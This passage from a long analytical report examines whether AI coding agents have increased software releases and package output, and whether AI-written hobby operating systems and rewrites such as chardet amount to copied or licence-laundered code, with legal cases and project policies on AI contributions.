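The programmer Mike Judge made a simpler version of the argument in September 2025, in *Where's the Shovelware?* Shovelware is cheap software that publishers put out in bulk. Judge reasoned that if AI tools made programmers as productive as their promoters said, there should at least have been many bad new programs, yet the counts of new releases he looked at were flat. This was a good argument at the time, since the number of new iPhone apps had hardly changed in the three years before 2025, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*.

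The counts then rose quickly. The research firm Sensor Tower counted nearly 600,000 new apps in Apple's App Store in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reported Sensor Tower's count for the first quarter of 2026 as 235,800, up 84% on a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) put the total for the first half of the year at almost 560,000. That implies about 108,000 new apps a month in the second quarter, compared with about 43,000 a month in early 2025. At this rate, 2026 will easily beat the record of 890,000, set in 2016.

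Appfigures, another research firm, has lower figures that also show growth. Its *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) reports 557,000 new apps for 2025, and MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) says Appfigures measured 60% growth in the first quarter of 2026. Productivity apps entered the top five categories of new apps in that quarter, and utilities moved up. Timers and note-taking tools usually belong in those two categories, so Sneddon's impression may be true of phones as well.

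The growth varies a lot between stores. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared four of them:

| Store | New programs a month before coding agents | New programs a month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
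| SourceForge (mainly desktop software) | – | No acceleration |

Google Play is still adding only half as many apps a month as in mid-2020, when it added over 120,000. SourceForge is the most relevant to Holwerda because it carries the kind of Linux and Windows programs that OSnews covers. Demirer and colleagues suspect that its developers use AI less. Someone who mainly follows desktop software could therefore have missed a boom that was obvious on the App Store.

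Flathub's catalogue can't show whether AI tools have produced more useful software for Linux. The tracker Flathub Updates began recording the catalogue's total size only on 15 October 2026, and the ban had kept most AI-generated applications out for months before that. In the four weeks up to that date, the tracker listed more than 1,000 updates to existing applications, many times the number of new applications. Counts of new applications leave out anything AI contributed to those updates.

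Programmers also publish packages of code for other programmers to use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found that yearly growth in new packages on PyPI, the main site for Python code, averaged 26% before ChatGPT. It fell to 1% between ChatGPT's release and February 2025, when coding agents began to spread, and then recovered to 23%. On crates.io, the equivalent for the Rust language, growth went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. This suggests that Judge's data were right for the chatbot years and that agents then increased growth, although PyPI has only returned to roughly its old pace.

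Packages that nobody updates after the first release could produce the same totals, so Malo and colleagues also made separate counts of PyPI projects with a second release within 90 days and Rust packages with more than one version. Growth sped up in those counts too. A second release is weak evidence of commitment, but these counts show that many of the new authors came back at least once.

The number of new public repositories on GitHub rose by 67% in a year. Malo and colleagues warn that spam, hiring and changes in US tax rules could also have affected such counts. Still, these explanations would have to account for why growth accelerated in several unrelated places at around the same time.

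### Coding agents in new projects

Coding agents often leave traces in a repository, such as a file of instructions for the agent or a line crediting it as co-author of a commit. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces and estimated that 22–29% had adopted a coding agent by late February 2026. When they repeated the search in early April, the estimate was 26–33%.

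The follow-up paper *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) examined 12,794 projects started after August 2025. Between 72% and 76% of them used agents. About four in ten of the new projects with agent files had agent help on more than a fifth of their commits, roughly twice the proportion among older projects. The real figures are probably higher, because developers can turn off the traces that agents leave.

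These projects all had at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, so the sample leaves out most of the throwaway programs that Holwerda was complaining about. The result is awkward for him because a reader who avoided every project with signs of agent use would miss about three quarters of the new ones that had attracted a little interest. However, a single instruction file counts as adoption, and in many of these programs an AI model did not write most of the code.

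The subjects of the new projects partly support his complaint. Older projects covered a broad range of topics, while the newer ones were overwhelmingly about AI, particularly agents and tools for using them. Many programmers are apparently using coding agents to build tools for coding agents. These may be useful to other programmers, but they offer little to an OSnews reader who wants, for example, a better file manager.

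### Much more code, slightly more finished software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see what happens to the extra code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks later. Autocomplete tools suggest code as a programmer types, while interactive agents write and edit it alongside the programmer.

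| Change after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Their explanation is that each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human work, such as testing, reviewing or deciding what to publish. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* while the human work stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

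G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily more of the earlier output can make up for less human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures were θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. An increase of 228% in lines of code means *A* = 3.28, which gives *G* = 1.54, or 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula as the new *A* gives 30% more commits, and three more rounds give 9% more releases, compared with an actual increase of 10%. Demirer and colleagues chose θ and σ to match these same figures, so some agreement is expected.

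The formula also limits *G* to 1.59 however large *A* becomes, so unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by at most 59%. Interactive agents exceed that limit, with 187% more files, because they also do some of the later work. If future agents do more of the testing and reviewing, the increase in releases could match the increase in code.

Some developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, and matching cannot fully correct for this. Randomised trials avoid the problem, but they have lagged behind the tools. In the research organisation METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers using tools from early 2025 were 19% slower with AI. When METR repeated the trial in late 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the newer estimate probably understated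 the speedup, because some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

### Whether people use the new programs

Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that App Store releases doubled in the first half of 2026 but downloads rose by only 2%. The small rise in downloads doesn't necessarily mean the new apps aren't useful, because people have limited time for their phones and won't install twice as many apps just because twice as many are released. If a good new app replaces a mediocre old one, its users benefit while total downloads stay the same.

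Demirer and colleagues used a better measure, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. For Apple and Android apps, the totals were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. For Chrome extensions, they continued to fall. Roughly the same number of users, or fewer, were therefore spread across more new apps. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

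The paper concludes that the extra apps have not given people better matches for their tastes either. The figures don't establish this, because a smaller share of a larger number can still be an increase. With 40,000 new apps a month, 21% reaching ten ratings is 8,400 apps. With 80,000 a month, 14% is 11,200. When the share falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings still grows if releases rise by more than half, and Sensor Tower reported an 84% increase for early 2026. Ten ratings is a very modest success, but it may be enough for a niche program.

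Three months is also a short time in which to find users, especially when so many apps compete for the same search results. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new apps are poor or just hard to find.

None of these counts include private software. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which 13,338 developers described the software they build in-house. About 77% wrote small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team, while only 19% were replacing a product they had paid for. In a McKinsey survey of organisations, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Nobody has checked whether the resulting tools work. In the US, ready-made software rose from 46% to 50% of companies' software investment between 2022 and 2025, so any move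 away from buying was small compared with the market.

A system administrator who commented on Holwerda's post is happy with programs that suit one person's habits, and compares them to a messy apartment that is cosy to live in but would need cleaning before guests came. Such programs are useful, but they aren't released for other people to download, so neither Holwerda nor a Flathub reviewer would see them.

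### A model of cheap coding and open source

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that more code could eventually leave everyone with fewer good programs. In the model, developers must invest in building a program before they know how good it will be. Quality follows a Pareto distribution, so most programs are mediocre and a few are far better. Once developers see the result, they share the program only if the reward from its users will cover the fixed cost of packaging, documentation and upkeep. That reward can be reputation, job offers or paid support. Existing programs also make new ones easier to write.

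In the short run, only developers use AI. Building becomes cheaper, so they build more programs. But the number of users is fixed, which means that more programs compete for the same people and each must be better to repay the cost of sharing it. With a Pareto distribution, these effects cancel out exactly:

programs shared = π / (τ × Λ^σ)

In this formula, π is the reward per user and τ is the cost of sharing. Λ and σ (not the σ in the previous formula) depend on how unequal programs are in quality and how easily one can replace another. The formula does not include the number of programs built, so when developers build more, they share as many as before and all the additional ones stay unshared. Koren and colleagues connect these unshared programs with "AI slop".

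In the long run, users turn to AI as well. An agent picks the open-source code and combines it, and the user never reads the documentation, reports a bug or sees an offer of paid support. Koren and colleagues assume that developers then earn nothing from that user. They give the example of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling websites. Its creator said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using it.

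With the paper's preferred values, and AI agents handling 70% of use, the formulas give these changes:

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Programs built | +16% | −74% |
| Programs shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared programs | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the short run, developers build 16% more programs but release the same number, so the share they release falls by 14%. The long-run collapse comes from the loss of rewards. Easier coding could make up for an 11% fall in the reward per user, but in this example the reward falls by 70%.

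The short-run prediction does not match the package sites, where developers have been sharing many more packages. One likely reason is that the model keeps the cost of sharing fixed, while real agents also write documentation and prepare packages. If that cost halved and the reward per user stayed the same, the model's formulas imply twice as many shared programs, with average quality about 18% lower. This closely resembles what Holwerda and Sneddon describe. Users in the model would still be better off, because the wider choice outweighs the drop in average quality.

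The long-run prediction assumes that developers want rewards from users who deal with them directly. This describes a company like Tailwind's reasonably well, but it poorly describes Isene, who writes programs for himself, or a company that pays staff to maintain code it needs. By October 2026, the counts of new packages and repositories showed no sign of the predicted collapse. Koren and colleagues also allow for a remedy, such as AI companies sharing subscription revenue with the developers whose code their agents use.

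### Large programs and improvements to old ones

Rewrites of large existing programs are the best counterexamples to the complaint that AI tools produce trivial software such as timers. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the Zig language to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

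Both companies have an interest in such stories, since GitHub sells Copilot and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude. But the programs exist and people rely on them, so coding agents can now manage more than simple applications.

The rewrites are much easier to check than the Flathub submissions, even when they involve more code. Bun's port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, whereas Flathub's reviewers were suspicious of Risuko for adding 80,000 lines in a few months. Nobody can read 49,000 lines a day carefully, so a project working at that speed has to rely on checking what the program does. In a rewrite, the old version already defines the correct behaviour, so engineers can give both versions the same input and investigate any differences. The developer of a new note-taking program has to decide what correct behaviour is, and may not notice when an agent gets it wrong.

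Bun and GitHub also had engineers who knew the old code, users who already depended on it, and money for upkeep. A typical hobbyist starts with none of these and could hardly spend $120,000 on a music player. Neither rewrite produced a new kind of program, so they are better evidence that AI can help with costly work on established software than that it produces original ideas.

The Craft suite is closer to what Holwerda asked for. Its developers set out to make open-source counterparts to 12 professional applications, including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues counted more than 2.6 million lines of Rust after 12 days of public work in autumn 2026, with an AI tool credited on at least 61% of the commits. More than 2,000 outsiders filed reports or requests. But the developers described every application as an early test version and rated the typical one 50% ready for real work.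 The suite will be a good answer to Holwerda if people can do their jobs with it a year from now.

AI has also helped to find faults in software that people already use. In April, Willison (2026) quoted the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who said that AI-generated security reports had been obviously wrong or poor until about a month earlier. Since then, he said, open-source projects had been receiving reports that were "good" and "real." Malis's discovery of faults in Postgres is a similar case. Repairs like these benefit people who never install anything new, so people asking where the good software is can easily overlook them. But *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents consistently made code more complex and increased the number of warnings from automatic checks.

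A hobbyist who revives a neglected program can get some of the advantages of a rewrite, because there is an older version to compare against and perhaps some users who still want the program. Risuko's developer revived Motrix, but Flathub's reviewers rejected the result.

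## Whether AI-written operating systems consist of copied code

Holwerda refuses to cover AI-written operating systems because he considers their code stolen. He gave no figures for the surge that prompted his statement of 1 July, but signs of one are easy to find. Three unrelated projects share the name VibeOS, apart from differences in capitalization, and a fourth is called Vib-OS.

### The new operating systems of 2025 and 2026

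Isene, who replaced nearly all his software with his own programs, announced Simplicity OS in *Building a 64-bit OS from Scratch with Claude Code* (2025). He wanted something new to tinker with. Claude Code wrote both the system and the announcement, and Isene put all the code in the public domain.

One of the VibeOS projects runs on the Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a small, cheap computer. It has a desktop, a web browser, a music player and the game Doom. Its developer says in *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code* that the project took about a month, with many breaks. They knew no systems programming and wrote none of the code, but they broke the work into small steps and learned to notice when Claude was going wrong. The system has no memory protection, so any program can interfere with any other. The developer never got Wi-Fi working on the Pi. They think it is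 probably possible, but they no longer want to work on the project.

viralcode's *Vib-OS* has more than 25,000 lines of code, and its developer bills it as the first vibe-coded operating system in the world. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI vibe-coded operating system is so bad it can't even run Doom*, a YouTuber who tried it could not get online and found that the browser icon opened an image viewer. It passed five of his nine tests. The developer replied that he had tested the version for ordinary PCs, which the project's own description calls buggy.

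In dburkart's *vibix* (2026), the developer leaves most of the development to AI agents. One agent plans the work, a second researches and writes designs, and others write and merge the code, in a loop that can run unattended. The project began in April 2026 and was still receiving changes on 19 May, when it had 56 open issues and three stars.

Matt Suiche's ntoskrnl-rs imitates the core of Windows. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026), a post narrated in the voice of an AI model, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote about 5,100 lines of code in 38 minutes and got the system to start and pass its own tests. Claude Opus 4.8 then spent eight days extending the system until it could load real Windows drivers and run a few small Microsoft programs, such as one that sorts text.

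Poseidon-fan's *linux-0.11-rs*, which appeared on the programmers' forum Hacker News in July, is a Rust rewrite of a 1991 version of Linux. The project's one-line description does not mention AI. Readers inferred the use of AI from the style of the documentation, so the project belongs here only provisionally.

### What a kernel does, and what a model can learn from

All of these projects include a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware for all other programs. When the computer starts, a small program called a bootloader loads the kernel and runs it. The kernel then sets up page tables, which translate the memory addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. Each program has its own table, which prevents it from accessing other programs' data.

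Interrupts come next. These are signals that a keyboard, disk or clock sends when it needs the processor to respond. Once the clock can interrupt the processor, a scheduler can pause one program and resume another many times a second. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open a file or send data, which it does through its file systems and its drivers, the code for particular devices.

Hobbyists have been working through these steps in roughly this order for decades and have written a lot of it down. The OSDev Wiki explains each step with sample code, universities publish small teaching kernels, and anyone can read all the source code of Linux or NetBSD. The Vib-OS project thanks the OSDev community for its resources. Koodihommia's *Building a ring-native OS with Claude* (2026) describes how a web developer took inspiration from SerenityOS, a hobby system whose code the developer found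 "incredibly readable".

Models very likely draw on this material, and the VibeOS developer noticed Claude doing so. Unless Claude first read much of the existing project, it fell back on code that looked like the first episode of a YouTube tutorial series. However, VibeOS never got a Wi-Fi driver, even though Linux has an open-source one for the Raspberry Pi. A model that could simply retrieve Linux's code should have found a driver easier to add. This is only weak evidence against copying, because a Linux driver depends on so much of the rest of Linux.

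The hardware also forces kernels to resemble each other. Suiche gives an example from the global descriptor table, a list of memory segments that the processor reads. Two instructions for moving between the kernel and ordinary programs work only if three entries in that table are adjacent and in a fixed order. Programmers who had never seen each other's work would therefore write the same lines, so matching code in a kernel is weaker evidence of copying than matching text in a novel.

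### Four claims in the charge of "stolen code"

Holwerda's phrase covers at least four claims:

- Companies trained AI models on programmers' code without their consent.
- The models sometimes reproduce that code word for word.
- Their output can be so similar to an existing program that it infringes copyright, even if few lines match exactly.
- The output arrives without the licence that governed the original, which is what he calls license-washing.

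Whether code has been license-washed depends on what its licence requires. A permissive licence, such as MIT or BSD, lets people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the author's copyright notice and the licence text. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL that covers Linux, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code under the same licence. The LGPL is a milder copyleft licence for libraries. Changes to the library stay under the LGPL, but a program that only uses the library can have other terms. Removing the copyright notice breaks a permissive licence too, so both permissive and copyleft code can be license-washed.

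Some of the code in these systems is openly copied. kaansenol5's *VibeOS* lists seven outside components with their licences, including Doom (GPL), a C compiler (LGPL), a Python interpreter (MIT) and the code for secure web connections (BSD). These components provide several of the features that make the system look impressive. MarvInt64's *VibeOS*, the other system of that name for ordinary PCs, also uses outside code for Doom, fonts and secure connections. Such reuse is normal open-source practice, and hand-written hobby systems do it too. Holwerda's charge must therefore be about the remaining code, whose sources nobody has listed.

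### Training without consent

Companies trained models on public code without asking each author. Michels and colleagues report that OpenAI trained Codex, the model behind the first GitHub Copilot, on 159 gigabytes of Python filtered from 54 million GitHub repositories. Most of the programmers who wrote this code had chosen their licences before anyone expected it to be used this way.

Whether AI companies need consent to train on copyrighted work is a legal question, and the American rulings of 2025 mostly favored the companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed copying, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar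 case, but only because the authors suing Meta had brought too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal. In a draft report that May, the US Copyright Office said it expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to.

Both cases were about books, and programmers who give code away might find it harder to prove lost sales. However, the fall in Tailwind's revenue that Koren and colleagues describe is the kind of harm Chhabria had in mind. In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows companies to analyse works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right, which few programmers had thought to do.

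The claim about consent is largely true, but it does not follow that the training was legally theft. One can still think the training was wrong, but that is no reason to single out operating systems, as Holwerda's statement did. The lack of consent also does not show that any passage in VibeOS or vibix comes from someone else's kernel.

### Word-for-word reproduction

Models can recite code from their training data. When GitHub studied Copilot in 2021, it found that about 0.1% of suggestions contained passages identical to training data. These were mostly passages that appear in many places, and Copilot was most likely to recite them when it had little surrounding code to work from. This is a concern for hobby kernels, because a new one starts with no code and the first things it needs are the most widely repeated.

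A later benchmark, LiCoEval (2024), gave 14 models descriptions of existing open-source functions and checked whether the code they wrote was too close to the originals to be a coincidence. Even for the best-performing models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the output was that close. Most of the models also failed to name the right licence when asked, especially for copyleft code.

Small rates can still matter in a large program. Suppose a kernel has 300 functions, and each has a 1% chance of closely matching somebody else's code. About three would match on average, and the chance of at least one match would be

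1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This calculation treats the functions as independent, which they are not, and the 1% comes from models much older than the ones that wrote most of these systems. But it shows that a developer could be right that 99% of the kernel is new while a critic is also right to expect a stolen function in it. The rates don't support Holwerda's claim that such projects "effectively consist" of stolen code.

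An actual kernel could be checked for copied code, since the likely sources are public. One could search Linux, the BSD systems, the teaching kernels and the OSDev Wiki for each function, and discard matches that the hardware requires. Some hand-written hobby kernels would need the same check, because people copy from tutorials too. If, for example, 3% of the functions in both groups matched, AI would have made little difference to the amount of copying. Suiche shows in detail how the Windows-like kernel passed its tests, but does not report comparing its code with anyone else's.

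The law is less favourable to AI companies on memorised text than on training. The writers who sued Anthropic did not allege that its model gave users copies of their books, so Alsup's ruling does not cover models that do. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. It held that both the lyrics stored in the model and those in its answers were copies. In the same month, the High Court in London decided that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A developer who publishes recited code could be liable under either approach, since copying need not be deliberate to infringe.

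### Similar code that does not match

Copyright can also protect a program against close imitation. American courts often follow a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A judge first separates the program's general ideas from the way its author expressed them. The judge then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, including standard techniques, public-domain code and anything required for efficiency or by the hardware, and compares only what is left with the alleged copy.

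That filtering removes much of a kernel, including the order of entries in the global descriptor table, the usual way of setting up page tables and the idea of a scheduler. It leaves the author's own choices, such as how they divided the work between functions or designed an unusual data structure.

Of the systems described here, linux-0.11-rs comes closest to copying, because it sets out to rewrite a particular program. Translating a work into another language normally requires its owner's permission, and that applies to programming languages too. The programmer Steve Klabnik, commenting under arto's post *Linux 0.11 rewritten in idiomatic Rust, boots in QEMU*, compared the old and new versions of "fork", the system call a running program uses to copy itself. The Rust version was slightly shorter and arranged somewhat differently, but he did not find it very different overall. He also thought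 that any implementation of that age would look much like this, so the resemblance could come from the task as well as from the translation.

The developer of linux-0.11-rs says openly where its design comes from, so "theft" is an odd word for it. Linus Torvalds released Linux 0.11 under his own short licence, before he adopted the GPL. That licence let people redistribute the system if they included the full source, kept the copyright notices and charged nothing. Whether linux-0.11-rs is lawful therefore depends on whether it follows terms like these, and the same would be true if a person had translated the code by hand.

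Suiche's kernel uses Microsoft's names for hundreds of internal operations because Windows drivers look them up by name. Using those names is much easier to defend legally than using the code behind them. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java when it copied the names and structure that programmers needed to write for Android.

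### License-washing and rewriting from a description

The best-known dispute about license-washing concerns chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 and released it under the LGPL. In March 2026 its current maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0 under the MIT license after Claude had rewritten the library from scratch. Other programs download chardet about 130 million times a month, according to *Chardet Relicensing Dispute Exposes How AI Rewrites Threaten Open Source*, so the license change affects many people.

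The Linux news site LWN quotes Pilgrim's objection that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the people behind it had had "ample exposure" to the original. He was comparing it with a clean-room implementation, a method that companies used in the 1980s to make PCs compatible with IBM's. One team studies the original program and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. If the two programs are similar, the second team can prove that it did not copy.

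In a reply that Willison reprinted, Blanchard said he had started in an empty repository without access to the old code and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL- or GPL-licensed code. He said he had then reviewed and tested every part. A plagiarism checker measured less than 1.3% structural similarity with earlier versions.

The empty repository proves less than it seems to, because Claude had very likely seen chardet during training. It is hard to verify that Claude followed an instruction not to use what it learned there. The similarity score is better evidence because it measures the finished code, not the intentions behind it. Richard Fontana, a lawyer who co-wrote the current LGPL, also judged Pilgrim's case by the code. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on 27 March, he saw no basis so far for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material that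 survived from the old versions. A clean room is a way to prove that no copying took place, but a program can be free of copying without one.

*License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026) reported on 13 March, at the height of the dispute, that nobody had taken legal action. It predicted that people would try the same with every popular library under the GPL or LGPL. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, treats the dispute as a test of whether anyone can use AI to move copyleft software to a more permissive licence. If so, copyleft authors would formally keep their rights, but a competitor could get round them by using a coding agent for a few days. That would be a loss to those authors even if none of their code were copied.

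A University of Washington project, *vibeOS*, generated its version of sed, a standard text-editing tool, from a design file that software had produced from sed's manual page. This is the easiest case to defend because the EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright does not protect what a program does, and the manual page describes little else.

The vibix project is harder to classify. Its research agent consults the OSDev Wiki, the Linux documentation and the processor manuals, and the developer jokes that it "reads more of the Linux source than most people ever will". It writes a design, and another agent writes the code, which dburkart offers under permissive licences. This resembles a clean-room process, in which one party describes the software and another implements it without seeing the original code, but the implementing agent probably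 runs on a model already trained on Linux. If it reproduced any GPL code, dburkart would have no right to put that code under an MIT licence.

Another developer used ChatGPT and Claude Code to let OpenBSD read and write ext4, the usual Linux file system, and said he had never looked at the Linux code for it. Sceptics found it hard to believe that the models had never been exposed to that code, since it is by far the best-known ext4 code.

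American law also forbids removing copyright notices in some circumstances, and programmers relied on this when they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in 2022. In 2024 the district judge dismissed that part of the case because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He let them pursue their claim that the companies had breached open-source licences, and they appealed against the dismissal. The ruling illustrates that the license-washing claim depends heavily on the other claims. Losing the notice is plainly a breach if a model reproduces a function exactly, but the licence may not apply if the output only does the same job.

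### Who owns code that an AI model wrote

Most of these developers license their systems, but a licence has force only if somebody owns the code. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make a person the author of what a model produces. People can claim copyright in the parts they write themselves and in how they select, arrange or change the output. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal over a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. daily.dev's *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* points out that the new chardet might therefore belong to nobody.

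The refusal settles little, because it left a lower court's decision in place without endorsing it, and because the owner of the picture had claimed no human contribution, whereas Blanchard says he reviewed and revised everything. The VibeOS developer, who wrote no code, has a weaker claim to copyright than Blanchard. Perhaps somebody could legally copy most of VibeOS and delete the MIT notice. Simplicity OS, which Isene put in the public domain, may already have been there under US law.

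A model's output can have no owner as a whole and still contain a stolen passage that belongs to a Linux developer. Declaring the whole output public domain would not change that. The lack of an owner creates a separate difficulty for an established project. One objection to the new ext4 code was that the project needs an author's permission to redistribute a file, and this code might have no author to give it. Others replied that code with no owner can be distributed without permission.

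### The reply that learning is not copying

Defenders of AI tools often say that models learn from code as people do. Torvalds studied Minix, a teaching system, before he wrote Linux, and nobody thinks studying it was theft. Alsup similarly likened Anthropic's model to a reader who aspires to be a writer.

This is a good reply to the claim about training, at least for people who do not think its scale or the money involved makes a difference. It does not answer the claims about reproduction and similarity, because a person who memorises a function and types it into a new program has copied it, even if they only meant to learn from it. It answers the claim about license-washing only if the model carried over only ideas, which is in dispute.

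Suiche concludes that Fable 5 was reasoning about the system, not just reciting code, on a problem with "no prior solutions to copy". While writing the kernel, the model identified that the code had to signal completion to the interrupt controller before switching to another task, or the controller could lock up. It also traced a failed test to a value that all threads shared when each needed its own.

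The corrections do suggest some understanding, but a programmer can copy a first draft and then debug it intelligently. The statement about prior solutions is also wrong. ReactOS, an open-source system compatible with Windows, has published its kernel under the GPL for more than two decades. This hobby system, written entirely by people, has also been accused of containing stolen code. In 2006 a ReactOS developer alleged that colleagues had derived some of the code from Microsoft's by reverse-engineering Windows, and the project stopped to audit its source.

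### Rules in operating system communities

Some operating system projects refuse AI-generated code because they cannot do that sort of checking. NetBSD adopted its rule in May 2024, as its *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) records. NetBSD developers must ask whoever wrote a piece of code whether they were the sole author and whether they copied any of it. A language model's answers would be unreliable, so NetBSD presumes that its output is "tainted", the project's word for code whose rights are in doubt. Developers may add such code only with prior written approval from the core team. NetBSD's presumption is more careful than Holwerda's position because it leaves room for code that somebody can show to be clean.

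Redox OS, a hobby system written in Rust, announced a stricter rule in its update for March 2026. It accepts no contributions from language models, a policy that is "not open to discussion". Its maintainers immediately close anything clearly labelled as AI-generated, including problem reports and descriptions of proposed changes, and they ban people who try to get round the rule. The rule was still in force in October, according to the catalogue Open Source Says No.

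OSnews' *Redox OS Archive* reported Redox's ban as "Excellent news" under a headline that described the code as "regurgitated" by AI. That word came from OSnews, and Redox's rule does not mention copying or give any reason for the ban. The blog post *Redox OS Draws a Line* (2026) suggests that a small team cannot spend hours reviewing what someone generated in 90 seconds, and that the policy shows what kind of contributor the project wants. These are reasonable guesses, but they would support the same ban even if every line were original. The post also acknowledges that nobody can reliably detect AI-assisted code. Because the rule targets what is "clearly labelled", it is easiest to enforce against contributors who are honest about using AI.

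Nearly all the new systems run in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer so that developers can test a kernel without restarting their own machine. QEMU's maintainers decline contributions that they believe contain AI-generated code. Contributors must sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit their work, and the maintainers doubt that anyone can honestly sign it for a model's output. The firmware project coreboot uses the same certificate but lets contributors sign it for AI-generated code. Coreboot's *Contributing* makes the signer responsible whatever tools they used, and the project removes or replaces code found to infringe someone's rights. QEMU's policy protects the project better, but it also excludes careful work that coreboot would accept at the risk of a messy removal later.

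Haiku's developers do not accept AI-generated contributions either, according to a participant in *[Heavily Moderated] What are your thoughts on allowing AI on the forum?*. Forum members were debating whether to also keep vibe-coded applications off the forum or out of Haiku's package collection. The same participant thought smart autocomplete differed from vibe coding in the quality of the result, but not in its use of resources or its dependence on closed technology. Others wanted Haiku to remain a place where people make things by hand. One member replied that good code is good code, and in *On The Merits Of LLMs* another complained that such rules block people who have finally managed to write a missing driver. Copying was only one of several concerns. Linuxiac's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs* reports that AerynOS, a Linux system in early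 development, gave ethical, environmental, quality and legal reasons for its own ban.

Some developers use AI for only some parts of a project. In a *Show HN* post, noone_youknow, whose small kernel Anos is hand-written, says Claude Code helps mostly with tests and documentation. A little AI code runs outside the kernel, but none goes into it, because noone_youknow found early on that the model was not great at code on that level.

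OSnews' *OpenBSD and slopcode* reports that OpenBSD's standard installation included AI-generated code, even though the project's leader objects to such code. It arrived in tmux, a widely used tool for managing terminal windows. Nearly six weeks after someone asked whether this was acceptable, the lead developers had not answered. If Holwerda applied his July reasoning consistently, he would have to stop covering OpenBSD too, or explain how much AI-generated code an operating system can contain before it counts as stolen.

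## How software platforms changed their rules

In October 2026, the developers of COSMIC, a Linux desktop from the computer maker System76, stopped accepting AI-generated contributions. That same month, Flathub began accepting AI-generated applications again, and NLnet, a foundation that funds open-source work, tightened its limits on AI. Policies differed partly because the organizations had different concerns. Flathub was mainly short of reviewers, while Codeberg was worried about the price of disks.

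### Flathub's three rules

Flathub's rule until late May allowed reviewers to refuse AI-generated submissions for poor code, according to Linuxiac. Reviewers could also refuse them for too little human involvement, a judgement that raspbeguy disputed.

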